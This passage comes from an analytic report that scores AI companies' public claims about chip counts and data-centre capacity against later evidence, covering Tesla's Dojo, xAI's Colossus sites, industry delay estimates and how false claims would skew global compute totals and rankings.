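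Tesla's plans for Dojo, a supercomputer built around its own chips, went much worse. In mid-2023, Tesla published a chart that marked the start of Dojo production and forecast 100 exaflops of computing power (100 billion billion operations a second) by October 2024. Tesla equated this to about 300,000 A100s, which is roughly 100,000 H100e. A year later, Musk expected the first version of Dojo to supply only about 8,000 H100e by the end of 2024. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, though Musk said the following January that work on a third version would resume.

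Tesla's total computing power nevertheless came fairly close to the figure on the chart, at perhaps 85,000 H100e by the end of 2024, because the company bought Nvidia chips. An analyst who had added the forecast for Dojo to Tesla's Nvidia purchases would have counted about twice as much computing power as Tesla had.

### The chips that went to X instead

In June 2024, CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails about chips meant for Tesla. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to X, his social media company, which was working closely with xAI. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for delivery in January and June. CNBC estimated that the swap delayed more than $500 million worth of Tesla's chips by months.

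Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. His explanation is plausible, because the Texas building meant to hold Tesla's next 50,000 H100s was still unfinished.

The swap didn't change the number of H100s in the world, and Nvidia was paid for them either way. But assigning the chips to companies by their original orders would have given Tesla 12,000 too many, about a third of what it had running that April, and X or xAI 12,000 too few. The error would have shrunk as X's orders reached Tesla, so a count of orders for all of 2024 could have been right about both companies even if a count for the first quarter was wrong.

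CNBC also reported that Nvidia employees thought Musk's April forecast of 85,000 H100s conflicted with Tesla's bookings. Tesla may still have reached that number by ordering more later or by receiving chips that another of Musk's companies had ordered. So even Nvidia's record of orders didn't reliably show how many chips Tesla would have by December.

If Musk's explanation is right, the swap did not change how many chips Tesla had working in early 2024. It would have changed only how many Tesla owned, and let X and xAI start using the chips sooner.

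## How the announcements compare with what was built

Later evidence is good enough to score 15 of the claims about the companies and sites in the preceding sections. The score is the amount that existed on the stated date divided by the amount claimed, so 0.5 means half of the claimed chips or power was there. The delay is the time from the stated date until the claim became true. The first ten rows are forecasts, the next five describe the present or recent past, and the last five can't be scored.

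| Speaker | Date | Claim | Stage claimed | Best later evidence | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Mid-2023 | 100 exaflops (about 100,000 H100e) by October 2024, when Dojo was the plan | Operational | Musk later expected only 8,000 H100e from Dojo by December 2024 | Below 0.1 for Dojo | Never came true |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2024 | "350k H100s by the end of this year" | Unclear, probably owned | Estimates of 370,000 to 460,000 Hoppers | 1.1–1.3 | Probably none |
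| Musk, Tesla | April 2024 | Roughly 85,000 H100s by the end of 2024 | Operational | 50,000 at Cortex, perhaps 35,000 elsewhere | 0.6–1.0 | 9 months at most |
| Musk, xAI | September 2024 | 200,000 chips within a few months | Operational | 200,000 by February 2025 | 0.5 after three months | 2.5 months |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | "more than 1.3 million GPUs" at the end of the year | Unclear | Estimates of 1.4–1.7 million owned, 1.0–1.3 million running | 1.1–1.3 owned, 0.8–1.0 running | None if owned |
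| Press, on Oracle | May 2025 | 400,000 GB200s, with Abilene fully operational by mid-2026 | Ordered, later operational | 168,000 delivered by June 2026 | 0.42 | About 5 months, unconfirmed |
| Altman, OpenAI | July 2025 | "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of the year | Operational | About 1.1 million, estimated from power | 1.1 (0.7–1.7 on other readings) | Probably none |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | 100,000 GPUs in Norway by the end of 2026 | Target | Partners halted the project | 0 | Halted |
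| Musk, xAI | July 2025 | First of 550,000 Blackwells online in a few weeks | Going online | 110,000 in October 2025, all around September 2026 | 0 | 2 months for the first, 13 for all |
| Amazon | October 2025 | 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year | Planned | 714,000 in Indiana, 1.03 million with Mississippi | 0.7 or 1.0 | Unknown |
| Musk, xAI | September 2024 | 100,000 H100s online | Operational | All running together later that month | About 1 if "online" meant powered | 3 weeks at most |
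| CoreWeave | March 2025 | More than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 | Operational | Reported power fits that many chips | About 1 | None |
| Musk, xAI | July 2025 | 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 | Operational | Anthropic's figure of more than 220,000 | At least 0.96 | None |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | Operational | Cloud spending implies 6% less computing power | 0.94 | None |
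| Musk, xAI | January 2026 | A gigawatt cluster at Colossus 2 | Operational | 239 to 490 megawatts | 0.2–0.5 | About 5 months |
| Microsoft (leak) | April 2024 | 1.8 million GPUs by the end of 2024 | Target | Nobody outside knows what Microsoft counted | Can't be scored | – |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | "Hundreds of thousands" of GPUs at Fairwater | Planned | No exact number | Can't be scored | – |
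| OpenAI and Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent | Nvidia warned that a final deal might never come | Can't be scored | – |
| Tesla | 2025 | 120,000 H100e at the end of September | Training capacity | No conversion method or outside count | Can't be scored | – |
| Amazon | February 2026 | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips | "Landed" or "deployed" | No independent count | Can't be scored | – |

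Statements about existing chips were much more accurate than forecasts. Four of the five were within about 6% of the later evidence, and only the gigawatt claim was far off. For five of the ten forecasts, the company had reached half or less of the claimed amount on the stated date. The accuracy of the other five depends on what the company was counting.

The five forecasts that clearly missed (Dojo, the two for Colossus, Abilene and Norway) each covered a single site, one country's project or one new machine. The forecasts that did better covered chips at several sites. A company with many sites can make up for a late building by filling another one sooner. But fleet forecasts may also look better partly because outsiders' estimates of a whole fleet could easily be wrong by 20%, which makes a miss harder to detect.

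Claims stated in gigawatts are not inherently more reliable than claims stated in chips. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts is one of the best supported in the table, while Musk's claim of one gigawatt is the least accurate of the statements about the present. However, outsiders can check power more easily than chip counts, so a similar exaggeration about the number of chips in a building might have gone unnoticed.

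Whether a claim was about current or future chips mattered more to its accuracy than where it appeared. Musk's posts about 100,000 and 230,000 chips were about as accurate as the count in CoreWeave's prospectus. Filings had the clearest advantage at Colossus 2, where SpaceX's prospectus gave a much lower and more accurate figure than Musk's post.

These patterns come from few cases, and seven of the 15 scored claims concern Musk's companies. Delays of a few weeks mean little because, as Epoch AI notes, high-resolution satellite images are sporadic. Some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power, and others when the computing cluster first comes online.

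### Delays across the industry

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that about 40% of US data center projects due that year were likely to be more than three months late. The estimate came from SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images. According to *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), SynMax looked for stages such as land clearing and foundation work, then compared them with permits, public statements and interviews.

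Images from early April of OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, showed six cleared plots, only one of them with signs of building work. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Oracle replied that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time.

Part of that disagreement is about what was due in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the entire 1.4-gigawatt campus was due in the second half of the year. Oracle scheduled only the first building for that period, with computing capacity to follow in 2027. The campus would be very late by Tom's Hardware's date but could still be roughly on time by Oracle's schedule.

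A similar claim, that half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled, came from different data, collected by the research firm Sightline Climate (2026). Sightline tracks 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts that developers have announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026, but only 5 gigawatts was under construction. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the year's capacity was unlikely to open by December. Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures in an article on April 1, and other outlets reported the delayed capacity as canceled.

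A later article, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, July 2026), attributes the same 777 sites, 16 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts to a firm called Currence. Because the figures are identical, the article isn't a second confirmation.

SemiAnalysis disputed the Bloomberg and Sightline figures, not SynMax's. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reported that SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months for sites that hyperscalers build themselves in North America. For sites they lease from other developers, it had moved by less than 5%. They made two main objections to Sightline's data:

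- Sightline had missed most of the construction. By SemiAnalysis's count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction.
- Most of the supposedly late capacity was never likely to open in 2026. It belonged to developers who had announced a date before securing permits, power or customers.

Other figures support the first objection. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives 8.5 gigawatts for the United States alone. Sightline leaves out smaller sites and those announced before 2024, so its sample has many new projects and few that are about to open.

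The second objection is that delays can be measured against dates the developer never set. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a Texas site, Cloudburst, that had planned to open 50 megawatts in 2026 out of an eventual 1.2 gigawatts. Some public trackers listed the entire 1.2 gigawatts as due that year. Those trackers would show a delay of more than a gigawatt even if the developer opened the 50 megawatts on schedule.

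SemiAnalysis's small revisions to its forecast don't show that companies met their announced dates. SemiAnalysis had already assumed that many wouldn't, and it places speculative projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast could stay almost unchanged even if half of the press releases proved wrong.

SemiAnalysis also documents serious delays at some projects. The developer of a New Jersey site for Nebius, a neocloud, had promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, but about 25 were ready in mid-December. At OpenAI's New Mexico site, Oracle expected to start delivering capacity in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects this to happen in 2029 because a gas pipeline the site needs has run into regulatory trouble.

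Analysts at the data company GlobalData wrote in MEED in June 2026 that 526 of the 583 data center projects announced in 2025 hadn't started construction. They rated 31 of the 526 as highly likely to start, 387 as moderately likely and 108 as unlikely.

The projects behind the 90% figure were only five to 17 months old. The same analysts say an AI data center typically takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so a project in this group could still be on schedule. The 149 projects from 2023 that also hadn't started construction are stronger evidence of trouble.

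| Source | What it counted | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax, for the Financial Times | US projects due in 2026 | Likely to be over three months late | About 40% of projects |
| Sightline | About 140 large projects worldwide due in 2026 | Unlikely to open by December | 30–50% of capacity |
| SemiAnalysis | Its own forecast for North America | Change over six months | About 1% for self-built sites, under 5% for leased ones |
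| GlobalData | 583 projects announced in 2025 | Not yet under construction | 90% of projects |
| Goldman Sachs | US data centers due within four quarters | Historically opened on time | About 72% |

These results can all be true at once. Sightline found that a little over a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, which is close to Goldman's average. All of the figures cover buildings and power, including some for ordinary cloud computing, so even if every project had been finished on time, they would not show how many AI chips were running.

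Each company also has something to sell. SynMax ends its posts by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Vulcan, its satellite tracking service, which is more valuable if developers' dates are unreliable. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts from its *Datacenter Industry Model* to hyperscalers, chip companies and investors, who have less reason to pay if cheap trackers work just as well. GlobalData sells access to its construction database, and Sightline used its finding to launch a newsletter. Goldman's investment bankers work on digital infrastructure deals. Each firm's headline favors its own product, though that doesn't make any of the numbers wrong.

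### How 2026 turned out

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* checked 168 projects that, according to a list from September 8, 2025, were supposed to open by June 30, 2026. It found that only 5.5 of the planned 11 gigawatts opened on time. SynMax thought that construction on 12 of the projects could not physically finish by the announced dates. Eleven of those projects slipped, and the average delay for the group was 282 days.

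About 10 gigawatts of capacity opened by June, close to the 11 on the list, but roughly half came from projects added to the database only after September. Large data centers usually take more than a year to build, so most of these projects were probably already under construction when the list was compiled.

An analyst who believed the list would therefore have been wrong about half of the listed capacity but would have overestimated the total by only about 10%. Halving the list to correct the first error would have made the total far too low.

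Estimates of how fast capacity grew over the whole of 2026 differ. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) attributed a US forecast of 21 gigawatts to SemiAnalysis. SynMax objected that land for about 2 gigawatts of that total had not been cleared by July, and that several more gigawatts would have to open unusually early. In September, SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* still put the 2026 total below 21 gigawatts, but now gave a shortage of advanced chip packaging as the main reason.

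In October 2026, Goldman raised its forecast of US data centre capacity at the end of the year by 5 gigawatts to 64, according to 金融界's *高盛：数据中心到2027年增长前景基本不变* (2026). It cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 gigawatts to 90. By late November, US capacity had grown by nearly 30% since the start of the year, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

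That growth can be roughly converted to gigawatts. In May, Goldman described 95 gigawatts as more than double the level at the end of 2025, which puts that level below 47.5 gigawatts. Growth of 30% would then have added at most about 14 gigawatts, while adding 21 would have required growth of at least 44%. The year's additions therefore look closer to SynMax's 14–16 gigawatts, although Goldman's notes may not all use the same starting level.

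The warnings about individual projects were largely right, but the industry grew much faster than in 2025. The Financial Times's 40% figure can't be checked yet, because a project due in December 2026 counts as more than three months late only if it is still unfinished at the end of March 2027.

### Who announces and who stays silent

The companies that announce chip counts aren't representative of those that buy chips. Large, fast projects get most of the publicity, which helps explain the low coverage that Pilz and colleagues found. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power but publish few counts. They also build fairly predictably, since SemiAnalysis's forecast changed least for the sites they build themselves.

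Exaggeration can help a company raise money. GlobalData's analysts think companies announced enormous projects in 2025 partly to raise capital. SynMax's *Vulcan providing critical equity insights for data center development* (2025) raised the concern that developers were using 2027 opening dates as "strategic placeholders" instead of realistic targets.

Announcing a large chip count can also attract employees. According to Epoch AI, Zuckerberg promised AI researchers "industry-leading levels of compute" when he was recruiting them in 2025. A company may also get better treatment from suppliers if it looks like a huge future customer. Manufacturers of some power equipment are booked for three or four years, and buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue. These deposits presumably influence suppliers more than announcements do.

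Announcing a data center costs little compared with building one. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for large new connections totaling more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Data centers made up over 87% of the requests. According to Goldman Sachs, developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site, so several plans may describe one future data center. Speculative requests slowed when Texas began requiring developers to prove they controlled the land and pay a study fee of at least $100,000.

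Companies also have good reasons not to disclose chip counts. A public count can inform competitors, show suppliers how badly a company needs more chips, and provoke opposition near the site. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that Goldman counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026 and linked 76 of them to local opposition. Developers who see those numbers may prefer not to publicize their next project.

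Failed projects can go unreported, just as successful ones can. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers who withdraw a proposal before a public vote and move the project to other land they control. If the first site was never public, nobody records a cancellation. The known failure rate for early plans can therefore be too low, even while well-publicized delays make construction look worse than it is.

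### One wrong claim in a total and in a ranking

If a company claims 200,000 H100e that don't exist, and an analyst adds them to the world total of 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026, the total rises by 1.3%. The error is 1% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and between 1.3% and 1.7% of the 12 to 16 million that were probably running.

If the analyst gets the total from chip sales, the false claim may change only how the analyst divides the chips among owners. The analyst would then assign 200,000 too many H100 equivalents to the company and 200,000 too few to owners who haven't announced anything.

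The error can be much larger if the analyst estimates the world total by dividing the company's count by its share of the world's stock. If the company really has 1.5 million H100e, a tenth of the world's stock, the false claim adds 200,000, or 13%, to its count. Dividing the inflated count by 10% gives a world total of 17 million instead of 15 million, an error of 2 million.

Claims made before chips are running can also add up, because they all inflate the total. At the end of 2025, an analyst who treated the 550,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 and the 400,000 at Abilene as already running would have overcounted by about 1.9 million H100e, more than 9% of all the computing power sold by then.

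A ranking of companies is far more sensitive than the total. The next table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the computing power that five AI developers were using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI.

| Developer | H100e in use | Lead over the next developer | 200,000 H100e as a share of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 160,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 393,000 | 13% |
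| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 194,000 | 17% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 381,000 | 20% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | – | 33% |

An extra 200,000 H100e would put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, or Meta's laboratory ahead of Anthropic. With the same addition, SpaceXAI would stay in fifth place but appear to have a third more compute than it did.

For DeepMind, such an error would be small compared with the existing uncertainty, because Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. SpaceXAI's interval is 149,000 wide, from 551,000 to 700,000, because Epoch AI can add up known sites. If the checks on those sites missed a false claim of 200,000, the estimate would fall well outside that interval.
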